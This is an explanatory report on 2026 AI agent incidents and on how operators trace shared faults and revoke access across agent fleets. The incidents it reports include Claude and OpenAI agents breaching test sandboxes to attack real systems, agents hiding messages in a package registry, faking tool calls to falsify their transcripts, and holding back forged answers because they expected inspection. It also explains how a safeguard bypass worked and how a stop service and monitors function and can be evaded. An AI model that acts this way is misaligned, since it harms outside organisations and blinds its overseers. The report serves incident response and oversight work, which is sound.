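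The open connection made all three incidents possible but does not fully explain any of them. A name clash triggered the first, instructions mentioning a nonexistent package triggered the second, and an unreachable target triggered the third. The models also reacted differently to signs that they had left the simulation. Anthropic notes that the newest model behaved best, but rightly warns against inferring a trend from three cases with different tasks. Calculating a failure rate for misconfigured tests from the six runs would also require knowing how many of the 141,006 runs had the open connection.

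In a fourth incident, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. The misconfiguration at Irregular cannot have caused this, so closing the connection there would not have been enough. The same model had failed in two organisations' environments, both times without its usual cyber safeguards.

On 30 July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By 31 August, it also blamed the models' tendency to explain away evidence that a target was real, and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In a later assessment, the company admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned of "misalignment of this severity".

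On 23 July, the day the review began, Anthropic halted all its cyber tests after finding transcripts that suggested the models had internet access. It confirmed the three incidents a day later. Tests inside the company resumed after a short pause, with better isolation and a monitor that can block an action before it runs. Tests by outside partners resumed after Anthropic set new rules for them. Before each test, partners must check that the sandbox is closed, confirm that the task can be solved, and tell the model what it may not do. The rules also call for telling models not to use the internet, an instruction that still applies if the connection turns out to be open, whereas the old prompt told them they had no access.

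Anthropic also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. Most of this training had restarted by the end of August, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor. In the spring, the company had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of them, and repaired those before putting them back into use. Reviewing environments one at a time takes longer than restarting them all together, but it let the sound ones return to use before the worst ones were fixed.

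### One contractor and several model makers

Models from Meta and Google were also involved in breaches during tests run by Irregular. The Claude, Meta and Google models were trained separately by different companies, unlike the research model and its descendants at OpenAI. Their most obvious link was the contractor, so each company had reason to suspect Irregular's environments before its own model.

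One misconfiguration may not have caused every breach. Anthropic attributes its open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which may not have affected other customers. If Irregular used the same network settings for everyone, a single mistake could have exposed all three companies. If each customer had its own settings, Irregular may have had a weak checking procedure that missed several different mistakes. Comparing the network settings used in each test would distinguish these possibilities.

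A contractor that runs many dangerous tests will appear in many incident reports, even if it is no more careless than others. Irregular asked models to attack computers in its tests, and in Anthropic's case the models had no cyber safeguards. Blaming Irregular alone would leave several failures unexplained, because OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute had incidents under broadly similar conditions in their own environments. According to Dubach, OpenAI said that other incidents involving Irregular and the institute were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

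### Which scope fits which diagnosis

The evidence supports stopping OpenAI's research model wherever its weights were running. Training had rewarded cheating and improvised communication, and a model keeps such habits in a clean environment. Models derived from it may have inherited them, so it was reasonable to stop those too until OpenAI could test them separately. The case for stopping every copy of GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker, because far fewer of its agents joined the attack and commercial safeguards seem to make the behaviour much rarer. Stopping only the tests that ran Sol without safeguards would have covered the combination that failed.

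Pausing only models above a capability threshold makes sense if the main worry is containment, because any model skilled enough to find unknown flaws may escape a sandbox that held its predecessors, whether or not it shares their training. But this approach misses failures that take little skill. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of Anthropic's three models, did the most serious damage, and it used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. A pause limited to the most capable models would have left it running with an open connection.

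If a test environment has an open connection, the lab should stop every test in it, whatever model the test uses. Stopping tests by environment is not enough when part of the fault lies in the agents, as OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows. The company had repaired the environment, but the model's tendencies and the unsolvable tasks were unchanged.

Suspending all work with a contractor is justified when an operator can't yet tell which of the contractor's environments are sound. After the breaches with Claude, Meta and Google models, an AI company could reasonably have suspended all its tests at Irregular until someone had checked the network settings, while its models kept working elsewhere. If the check found a setting that Irregular used for every customer, the suspension should extend to every customer. If it found only Anthropic's misunderstanding, the other companies could resume once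 they had explained their own breaches.

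## Working out which other agents a fault has reached

When one agent fails, its operator rarely knows the cause at once. With good records, the operator can still work out which causes are possible and which other agents each would reach, then run tests that may show some causes to be much more likely than others. The records must be kept before the failure, because nobody will remember which version of a file 40 agents were reading at the time.

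### Records to keep before a failure

The basic record is an inventory of agents and the parts each one depends on:

| Record for each agent | What it lets the operator find out |
|---|---|
| Model version, and any parent model | Which agents ran on the same or related weights at the time |
| Full text of the system prompt | Which agents had the same instructions |
| Files and memory entries read or written, with times | Which agents took in a bad line, and which may have copied it |
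| Tools and tool servers, with versions | Which agents used a faulty tool |
| Credentials | Which entries in other systems' logs belong to this agent |
| Parent agent and sub-agents | Where the task came from, and which agents this one started |

Linking each agent to its parts turns the inventory into a dependency graph. The links up from a failed agent lead to everything that could have caused the failure, and the links down from any of those parts lead to the other agents that use it. In the hypothetical fleet of 40, an agent in group A is linked to model M1, the instruction file R, the hosting platform and its own inputs. R is linked to groups A and C. If agents in A and C both failed from one cause, the firm could rule out M1, because group C runs on M2.

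Each link needs a date, because if someone added a bad line to R on Tuesday, an agent that last loaded the file on Monday has not read it. Each link also needs to show whether the agent read or wrote the file, since an agent that writes to a file can pass a fault to every later reader. A list of permissions is a poor substitute because it shows everyone who could have read R, which may be the whole company, rather than those who did.

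Guidance for operators now recommends keeping most of these records. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry coalition, recommends inventories of datasets, models, prompts and dependencies. The report from a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents held by NIST, the US standards agency, adds identities and outside suppliers to that list, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

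Credentials seem to be a common gap in responders' inventories. Saul (2026), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, told the workshop that AI systems create service accounts, keys and tokens that never appear in them. Saul runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, but gave no figures. A trade survey from NHI Management Group found that only 52% of companies could track and audit the data their agents access, though the survey is at best a rough guide.

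Even a leading AI company can lose track of its models, as OpenAI did with the checkpoint it overlooked in July 2026.

Detailed logs also create a privacy risk, because prompts and tool records often contain customers' private information. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that participants in the NIST workshop saw a conflict between keeping these records for investigators and protecting the information in them. NIST plans new guidance on logging but has set no deadline.

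### Exposed, susceptible and affected agents

An agent is exposed if it uses the suspect part, susceptible if certain tasks would make the fault show in its behaviour, and affected if it has already acted on the fault.

Suppose the bad line in R is a false statement that inactive customers have agreed to the deletion of their records. All 20 agents in groups A and C are exposed. Perhaps eight of them are susceptible because they work on customer accounts and have permission to delete, and three of those have already deleted records. The firm has to repair the damage from those three and keep the other five from deleting records. It also has to correct the file for all 20, because a new task or permission could make any of the remaining 12 susceptible.

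In July 2026, during the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, an agent got the company's package registry to store the agent's own software under the name of a trusted container image, a ready-made package from which test machines start. Many machines may have been exposed, since any that started from that image afterwards could have run the agent's code. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any machine had run the code. The strength of that finding depends on how completely the logs recorded which machines fetched the image.

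### Searching the logs

Counting failures will usually miss susceptible agents, so the operator should also search for precursors, which are things the failed agent did, or that happened to it, shortly before it failed. In the example, the firm could look for agents that opened R and then listed inactive accounts. The search should include commands that the database refused.

OpenAI discovered by matching precursors that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its break-in. It had also seen the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's registry server in its own investigation. Any one of these matches might have had an innocent explanation, but together they were hard to explain unless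 the two companies were investigating the same attack.

The earlier history of that incident shows the limits of such searches. By 26 May, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board in the registry. Searching the registry for similar notes might have shown, six weeks before the attack, how many agents were involved. But the agents wrote their May messages inside files and used folder names for the board they set up in July, so a search for the old kind of note would have missed the new board. An operator therefore also needs to look for the general behaviour, which in this case was agents leaving text for each other in a place meant for software.

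When there are thousands of transcripts, AI models do much of the searching, and somebody has to check their findings. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published voluntary practices for incidents in the training and testing of advanced agents. According to the National Law Review's summary, the practices call for investigating similar agents, having people verify key facts, and cross-checking with models from outside the family that failed. A model from the same family may have the blind spot that caused the failure, and Goel and colleagues found that models grade similar models too generously.

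A model from another family can still miss things, and small changes to the question it is asked can change how many agents it flags. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it used an AI classifier to look for agents interested in tampering with their own transcripts. The version in its report flagged at least 20%, but earlier versions with looser criteria had flagged about half.

One remedy is for a person to read a random sample of the transcripts that the classifier cleared. If the classifier cleared 1,200 and the person finds the fault in three out of 100, about 36 of the 1,200 probably contain it. The sample is small, so the true number could be from about seven to 100, but the operator at least knows it isn't zero.

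### Replaying the failure and swapping parts

A replay gives an agent the same task again, in an isolated environment with invented data, to see whether the failure recurs. The operator should begin with an exact copy of the failed agent, including its model version, prompt, files, messages and tool responses. If the failure does not recur in that copy, replaying the task on other agents is unlikely to reveal much.

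One run is seldom enough to tell whether an agent has the fault, because outputs vary by chance. The NIST workshop saw this variation as an obstacle to reproducing incidents. Even if a fault appears in none of 30 runs, its true rate could still be nearly 10% at the 95% confidence level.

Once the copy fails reliably, the operator can change one part at a time. Removing an email that only the failed agent received tests for a local cause. Restoring last week's version of R tests for a fault in the file, and running the copy on M2 instead of M1 tests for a fault in the model, although M2 may have faults of its own.

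Swapping two parts at once is less useful than swapping one. OpenAI's repeat tests with commercial safeguards changed both the system prompt and the harness, so they can't show which change made the difference.

The part to swap may be a single sentence. For example, the prompt for the three Claude break-ins included a false assurance that there was no internet access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* attributes the fact that Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise to this sentence and to the lack of any stated limits on access. Running the same models on the same tasks with a truthful prompt, in a sealed environment, would show how much of the behaviour came from that sentence.

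When the operator replays the task in other agents, it should leave out anything that only the failed agent had read. For example, if a malicious email caused the failure and the replay includes it, agents from every group might obey it, and the operator would wrongly conclude that they all had a faulty part. The result would show only that these agents would be vulnerable if such an email reached them.

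The US agencies also recommend replaying a recorded incident after an operator has strengthened its controls, to see whether they would have caught it. This replay does not show which other agents would behave in the same way.

### Working out the odds for the fleet of 40

The operator can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each possible cause after a test. The operator multiplies each cause's prior probability (its probability before the test) by the probability of the observed result if that cause were the true one. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the updated probabilities.

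Suppose an agent in group A has deleted customer records. The firm uses past incidents and the dates of recent changes to estimate the probability of each cause: 0.49 for a local cause, 0.20 for a fault in M1, 0.30 for a fault in R and 0.01 for a fault in the common platform. A fault in M1 or the platform also reaches group B, so the initial probability that B is affected is 0.21. A fault in R or the platform also reaches group C, so the initial probability for C is 0.31.

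The firm now replays the task once in B and once in C. In a group with the faulty part, the replay reproduces the failure with probability 0.7. In any other group it does so with probability 0.05, since any agent occasionally deletes the wrong thing. If the failure recurs in C but not in B, the calculation is:

| Cause | Prior | Chance of this result (not in B × in C) | Product | Updated probability |
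|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.49 | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 | 0.0233 | 0.10 |
| Model M1 | 0.20 | 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.0150 | 0.0030 | 0.01 |
| File R | 0.30 | 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.6650 | 0.1995 | 0.88 |
| Platform | 0.01 | 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.2100 | 0.0021 | 0.01 |

The probability that the cause reaches B has fallen from 0.21 to about 0.02, and for C it has risen from 0.31 to about 0.88. The other possible results are less decisive:

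| Where the failure recurs | Chance of this result | Reaches the rest of A | Reaches B | Reaches C | Reaches D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | – | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| C only | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| B only | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Neither | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Below 0.01 |

The most likely result is that the failure recurs in neither group, which halves the probabilities to about 0.10 for B and 0.15 for C. This result is also the easiest to misread, because it can seem to clear both groups. Whether the probabilities are low enough to keep B and C running depends on what would be lost by stopping them. The other nine agents in group A are still at 0.24, because they share both suspected causes with the agent that failed.

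If the failure recurs in both groups, the platform becomes a serious possibility as the cause, with a probability of 0.21. The firm should then replay the task in group D, which has neither M1 nor R. That probability would rise to 0.79 if the failure recurred there and fall to 0.08 if it did not.

The firm's priors are partly guesswork, but they matter less when the test result is clear. If the firm had given M1 a prior of 0.40 and a local cause 0.29, a recurrence in C only would still have brought B down to about 0.04. With no recurrence in either group, B would have stayed at 0.25 instead of 0.10, so colleagues who disagreed before the test would probably still disagree after it.

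The calculation omits the possibility that M1 misreads an ambiguous line in R that M2 reads correctly. Neither B nor C has both M1 and R, so these tests can't distinguish this fault from a local one. If the firm moved 0.10 of prior probability from the local cause to this one, the probability that the fault reaches the rest of group A would be about 0.40 after two clean replays. Testing another agent from group A would help to distinguish the two causes.

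### When the tests mislead

A probability of 0.7 is optimistic for a fault that few inputs trigger. If a replay reproduced such a fault only one time in ten, clean runs in both groups would leave B at 0.20 and C at 0.30, almost where they started. A name clash like the one that misled Claude Opus 4.7 can cause a fault that appears this rarely. In the case that Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes, models considered attacking the real website only a small fraction of the time, so someone who checked a handful of runs would probably have seen nothing wrong.

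Repeating the replay helps if it missed the fault by chance. After three clean runs in each group, with the original figure of 0.7, B would be at about 0.01 and C at about 0.02. But if the replay leaves out the real trigger, such as an odd character in one customer's name, it will miss the fault every time, and three clean runs are little better evidence than one. The operator should vary the input, preferably using records from the failed agent's work.

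Models may also behave differently when they think they are being tested. The agents in the Hugging Face attack refrained from submitting forged answers because they expected a grader to inspect their transcripts. An agent that expects inspection during a replay could therefore look sounder than it is. A replay could also make an agent look less sound than it is. Some of the Claude models attacked real systems after concluding that they were in a simulation, so an agent that notices the customers in a replay are invented might delete them more readily than real ones.

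If this raised the chance of a false alarm from 0.05 to 0.3, a recurrence in C only would raise the probability that the fault had reached C to 0.55 instead of 0.88. Logs of ordinary work avoid most of this problem, because they record what agents did when nobody was testing them.

Operators often depend on suppliers for the evidence, because model makers, cloud companies and resellers may hold the technical records. ExecutiveGov reports that the NIST workshop called for contracts that guarantee access to these records. Without such a contract, an operator may not learn whether the supplier changed the model on the day of the failure. The operator could get a rough answer by sending the model the same questions every day and noting when the answers change.

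Tracing a fault to the training that produced it usually requires the developer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation could take weeks or months, far longer than most operators can leave suspect agents running. Even the developer's researchers may be unable to run the model. METR could not run the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Locking the weights away was a sensible way to contain it, but also ruled out replays. A laboratory that has locked a model away could let a small team run it in a sealed environment.

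The evidence may also disappear before anyone asks for it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, says that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach by its agents after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies. With 90-day logs, Australia would have had six days to save its earliest records of the breach, and the three companies would already have lost those records.

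An agent may also be able to alter its own log. METR found faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, about 7% of the total. Agents had found a way to display one command while running another. In one transcript, the displayed command should have printed "REAL", but the output shown was "SPOOFTEST". The fakes that METR noticed were small experiments, and the steps that set them up were still visible in the transcripts. More skilful fakes would have been harder to find, and METR's classifier missed some fakes, including those by the agent that had founded the main message board.

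The safest check is to compare an agent's log with the records of the systems it acted on, which works only if each agent has its own credential. The TechRadar article recommends treating an agent's account of its own actions as a claim rather than as evidence. The database in the example keeps its own list of deletions, which the agents cannot edit unless someone has given them administrator access.

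Dates help least when several things changed at once. Suppose that the supplier updated M1 on the same night that a colleague edited R, and the failure came the next morning. The two changes are equally suspicious, but the firm can separate them by undoing one at a time:

| True cause | Old model, new file | New model, old file |
|---|---|---|
| The model update | No failure | Failure |
| The edit to the file | Failure | No failure |
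| The two changes together | No failure | No failure |
| Either change alone | Failure | Failure |

An operator who stopped the failures by undoing only the model update could not tell whether the cause was the update alone or its combination with something else. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) treats an incident as a chain of causes, which can include a model's training, the conditions around the agent and the agent's own reasoning errors. Removing any one of these causes may stop the failure without showing that the others are harmless.

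Each additional change doubles the number of combinations to test, from four for two changes (including undoing neither and undoing both) to 32 for five. Each combination needs many runs, so it takes less work to change one shared part at a time and wait a few days before changing the next. However, operators can't make their suppliers wait. If the supplier has retired the old M1, the firm can test the new model with the old file, but not the old model with the new file. If the test it can run produces no failures, the firm can't tell whether the edit to R causes failures alone or only with the new M1, so it doesn't know whether group C is at risk.

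## What a revocation switches off and how it spreads

An agent needs a model, tools, credentials and instructions, and the operator can withdraw each of these separately. Each withdrawal affects a different set of agents and leaves different things running. For example, an operator that doesn't know whether group C is at risk can still revoke that group's permission to delete records and let its agents continue their other work.

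### Where an operator can cut

| What the operator withdraws | Agents it catches | When it takes effect | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | One agent on its current task | Usually within seconds | Other sessions, and any programs the agent has started |
| A credential | Every agent that uses it | At once, or when cached permissions expire | The agent, with its other credentials |
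| A tool | Every agent that calls it | At the next call | The agent, with its other tools |
| A version of a prompt or file | Every agent that reads it | When each agent next loads the text | All the agents, some with the old text still in their working contexts |
| Access to a model | The jobs or accounts the operator cuts off | At the next request to the model | The harness, programs already started, and all credentials |
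| The model itself | Every agent that uses it, at every customer | At the next request, but only on computers the supplier controls | Downloaded copies, and agents that switch to another model |

OpenAI uses the narrowest of these cuts for agents that work alone for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes failures that the company's tests had missed and that appeared when staff used a model trained for such work. The company paused access to the model, then restored it in limited form with a monitor that reviews everything an agent has done in a session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the agent continue if the alarm was false. Pausing one session disrupts little work, but the decision to resume falls to a user who wants the task finished and may not know that the monitor has paused similar sessions.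 The operator has to collect the alarms in one place to spot a shared cause.

An agent that loses a credential still has its model and may look for another way in, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. It is therefore safer to cut off a misbehaving agent's model first and its credentials immediately afterwards. Both steps are necessary because a program the agent has already started can keep using the credentials without the model.

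### Withdrawing a part instead of stopping the agents

When an agent in the hypothetical fleet of 40 deletes customer records, stopping groups A and B protects the firm against only some of the possible causes. If the firm instead removes the permission to delete from all 40 agents, none of them can delete more records, whatever the cause. A revocation that covers few permissions can cover many agents without stopping much work. For example, if deletions make up 5% of the fleet's work, the firm loses the equivalent of two agents' work, compared with 20 if it stops A and B.

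Revoking only the agents' permission to delete protects the firm only from the harm it has already seen. A model update that makes agents careless about deletions may also make them careless about refunds. The firm also has to remove the permission in the database itself. If it only removes the delete function from the agents' list of tools, an agent that can run commands may write its own delete request to the database.

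OpenAI has twice limited a pause in this way. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it paused its frontier models in research clusters only for runs that could execute code or reach the internet. When it resumed training after the wider pause in September, it cut the models off from the internet, according to a Russian news report, The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Cutting the connection works only if the isolation holds, and the isolation failed in July.

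### Revocation along chains of delegation

An agent that starts sub-agents often passes some of its authority to them, and they may pass it on. Database engineers faced this problem with human users half a century ago. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes a solution for System R, an experimental IBM database. Whoever creates a table can grant other users permission to read it, add to it or delete from it. The creator can also attach a "grant option", which lets the recipient grant the same permission to others.

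Under their rule, a revocation leaves everyone with the permissions they would have had if the revoked grant had never existed. Users who held a permission only through that grant lose it, and so does anyone they passed it to, unless that person also holds it from an independent source.

To apply the rule, the database records the time of every grant. When a user loses one source of a permission, the database finds the user's earliest remaining grant of that permission. It then cancels every grant of it the user made to others before that time, because without the revoked grant the user would not yet have had the permission. It repeats the process for each person affected.

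The times also prevent two users from preserving a permission by granting it to each other. Suppose that X receives a permission at 9:00 and grants it to Y at 9:10, and Y grants it back to X at 9:20. If X loses the original grant, X's only remaining source is Y's grant from 9:20. That grant came too late to support the one X made at 9:10, so both users lose the permission. Purdue University's *The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, a set of lecture slides from 2005, describes the mechanism as essentially unchanged in the databases of that time.

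Now suppose that the users are agents:

- At 9:00 the owner of a customer database lets a coordinating agent read and delete records, and pass on both permissions.
- At 9:10 the coordinator starts a cleaning agent and a billing agent, and gives each of them both permissions with the same right to pass them on.
- At 9:20 the billing agent starts a helper and lets it read records.
- At 9:30 the finance department, which has its own authority from the owner, also lets the billing agent read records and pass on that permission.

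At 10:00 the coordinator deletes the wrong records, and the owner revokes the coordinator's permissions. The cleaning agent loses all its access. The billing agent can no longer delete records but can still read them, because finance allowed it to. The helper loses its access because the billing agent granted it ten minutes before finance allowed the billing agent to read the records. If finance had done so at 9:15, the helper would have kept its access, whether or not it was sound.

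The rule can also remove less than the owner expects. If the coordinator had held both permissions from another department since 8:50, the owner's revocation would not have affected any of these agents. Griffiths and Wade proposed labelled grants for such cases. When someone revokes a labelled grant, the database also cancels everything the recipient passed on under that label, even if the recipient has the same permission from elsewhere. An operator could label grants by task and then withdraw all the authority it had given for one task. The harness would have to attach the label automatically, since an agent might leave it off.

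Permissions and faults can spread by different routes. The billing agent gets its permissions from finance, not the coordinator, but the coordinator may have given it the same bad instruction that the coordinator followed. The cleaning agent may be working correctly. The owner can use the records of who granted what to predict what a revocation will do, but not to tell which agents are at risk.

### Choosing how far a revocation spreads

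Later researchers gave the person revoking more choice. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) added a revocation that does not cascade, which takes a permission from one user but leaves in place what that user had granted to others. *Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) then classified revocations along three dimensions, which *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* (Cramer and Casini) summarises as follows.

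Propagation is how far the revocation reaches down the chain of grants. A local revocation affects only the direct recipient, while a global one also affects everyone the recipient passed the permission to. Dominance is whether the revocation also affects permissions the recipient holds from other grantors. A weak revocation leaves those permissions in place, while a strong one also removes the ones given by grantors whose own authority depends on the person revoking. Resilience is whether the effect lasts. A non-resilient revocation deletes a grant, which somebody else can then replace. A resilient one adds a prohibition that overrides any new grant until someone lifts it.

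With two options on each dimension, there are eight types of revocation. Three of them would have these effects in the example:

| Type of revocation | Coordinator | Cleaning agent | Billing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, weak, non-resilient | Loses both permissions | Keeps both | Keeps both |
| Global, weak, non-resilient (Griffiths and Wade) | Loses both | Loses both | Can still read |
| Global, strong, resilient | Loses both | Loses both | Loses both |

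The right choice depends on the reason for the revocation. Cramer and Casini compare an employee who changes jobs, whose earlier grants can reasonably stand, with one who has abused their access, whose grants should be revoked. If the owner is retiring the coordinator because a cheaper agent can do its work, a local revocation is enough. If the coordinator may have passed on a bad instruction, the owner has reason to use a global, strong revocation. Resilience matters more for agents than for employees, because software that automatically restarts a failed agent may also restore its permissions within seconds.

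Cramer and Casini also found flaws in the original definitions. Suppose the owner had given the cleaning agent permission directly, and the coordinator was about to grant it the same permission. If the owner made a strong, global deletion of the coordinator's rights just before the second grant, the cleaning agent would keep its access, but if the owner did so just after, the agent would lose even the permission it had received directly. When agents delegate many times a minute, timing could determine which of them keep working. They also consider two of the eight types of revocation contradictory, because a revocation can't both leave other people's grants alone and override them.

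### OpenAI's Control Room

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a central stop service, after struggling through the summer and autumn to stop its own research agents. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that covers all use of models in the company's research, including training, evaluation and data processing. The system works by controlling access to the model, so it doesn't depend on an agent or its harness to obey an order.

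When a researcher starts a job, the job registers with Control Room and receives a unique identifier, which it attaches to every request for model output. Any job that involves agents must also have an approved safety case, a written argument that it is safe enough to run. Before answering a request, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks whether the job still has permission. Once a person or a monitor orders the job to stop, Control Room refuses permission and the engine produces no more output for it.

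OpenAI put the check in the engines because many teams write research jobs and often change them. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the engines use fewer and more uniform code paths. With the check there, a bug in one team's code shouldn't stop a shutdown from working.

A stop takes effect at most 35 seconds after the order arrives. In 35 seconds, an agent that deletes 20 records a second can delete 700. The delay comes from caching, in which the system briefly reuses a recent permission instead of asking the central service again. OpenAI hopes to reduce the delay to zero. Griffiths and Wade accepted a similar delay in 1976, when System R checked a user's permission once at the start of work on a table and kept the answer until the end of the transaction.

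People can take much longer than that to decide. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains why staff took two and a half hours to stop the September run in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent's request, and a reviewer acknowledged it about three minutes later, but staff were confused about whether the run should have stopped automatically. If the monitor had triggered a stop through Control Room when it raised the alert, the run would have ended within 13 minutes of the request. Monitors can now trigger stops, though OpenAI has not published how often they do or how many of their alerts are false.

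A Control Room stop applies to a whole job, including every model the job uses. That would suit a failure caused by the task or the test environment. To stop every agent that had read one bad file, staff would first need a list of the jobs running those agents. Stopping those jobs could also stop many sound agents.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) points out that the job's code keeps running after a stop. The code can no longer get output from a model, but a script an agent wrote earlier might still copy files or send requests. Control Room also can't recall a message, retrieve stolen data or delete a package an agent has published. To contain an agent like those in the July attack, staff would still have to cut off its network access, disable its credentials and search for what it had left behind.

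If the engines can't reach Control Room, they refuse every request, so an attacker can't resume a stopped job by crashing Control Room. At the time of the announcement, this protection covered research on frontier models, and OpenAI expected to extend it to the remaining research within days. ChatGPT and other public services are outside Control Room and have separate systems for taking models offline.

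However, this design makes Control Room itself a shared component, so its failure would stop every research job that depends on it. An outage lasting 0.1% of the year would stop them all for almost nine hours. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* describes a small failure of this type on 9 July 2025. Engineers made a faulty code change to a group of control computers that mainly handled low-priority work. The group also managed some public services, so the fault disrupted one model for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search for about 35.

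Refusing all requests protects against a missing answer from Control Room, but if a bug or an intruder made Control Room approve a stopped job, the engines would resume work for it. A stop would also have no effect on an engine that never checked with Control Room, so OpenAI continuously searches for unauthorised engines. OpenAI has published no independent assessment of whether the system can still be bypassed.

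### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A model supplier can revoke access much more widely by withdrawing a model from all its customers. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after releasing them. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

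At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

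According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. With certain prompts, the model identified software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

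If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension kept very little from attackers. But the company was testing its own product, and the government may have worried about what else the bypass could unlock. Still, the order didn't fit that worry well. It barred people by nationality, so Americans could have kept using the bypass if Anthropic had been able to carry out the order as written. It also covered Mythos, which had fewer safeguards to bypass.

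The suspension was wider than the order required because Anthropic could switch off a model but couldn't separate its users by nationality. An operator of AI agents has the same problem if its platform can stop only the whole fleet, or if its records don't show which agents read a file. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to assess users' nationality.

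Customers who depended on Fable had to use something else. In Anthropic's own products, new sessions moved to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8, and existing Fable sessions ended with an error. Requests that named Fable through the developer platform also failed. Anthropic advised companies that had built Fable into their software to move to other models, according to AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an Estonian article based on reporting by Bleeping Computer. Anthropic's two statements don't give the number of customers who switched or describe how well their agents worked afterwards.

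Automatic replacement keeps agents working, but it moves many of them at once to a model that their operators may not have tested with their prompts. The agents keep their credentials, tools and memory, including any bad notes. For an agent with permission to delete records, an error may be safer than an untested substitute. Most customers could probably manage without Fable because they had been using other models the week before. If Anthropic had withdrawn it after a year, many more prompts and tools would have needed rewriting.

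Anthropic restored the models in stages. On 26 June the government allowed it to return Mythos to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the order. Access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds was to follow as quickly as possible. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

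By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. This fix was much narrower than withdrawing the model, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic needed time to build and test it, so a temporary suspension followed by a narrower control can make sense when the danger is serious enough, but the evidence of danger that Anthropic described in this case was thin.

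### What a revocation can't reach

Some credentials keep working after their owner has cancelled them. Many services accept a signed token until it expires, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid, and the certificates that identify websites have a similar weakness. NHI Management Group's glossary entry *Revocation Propagation* explains that a revocation has to reach every cache, downstream service and delegated agent that might still accept the old permission.

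If a token lasts 24 hours and its owner cancels it at a random moment, services that check only its expiry time will accept it for another 12 hours on average. A 15-minute token cuts that average to seven and a half minutes, but each agent must then renew its token 96 times a day. The renewal service becomes another component that all the agents share, and if it fails, the whole fleet loses access within 15 minutes.

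Cutting an agent off in the middle of an action can itself do damage. If an agent is moving records by deleting each one and then writing it elsewhere, stopping it between the two steps loses a record. A database can undo an unfinished transaction, but it can't undo an email or a bank transfer that the agent has already sent. The operator may want to let some actions finish, block new ones, and keep a list of any actions it has to reverse by hand.

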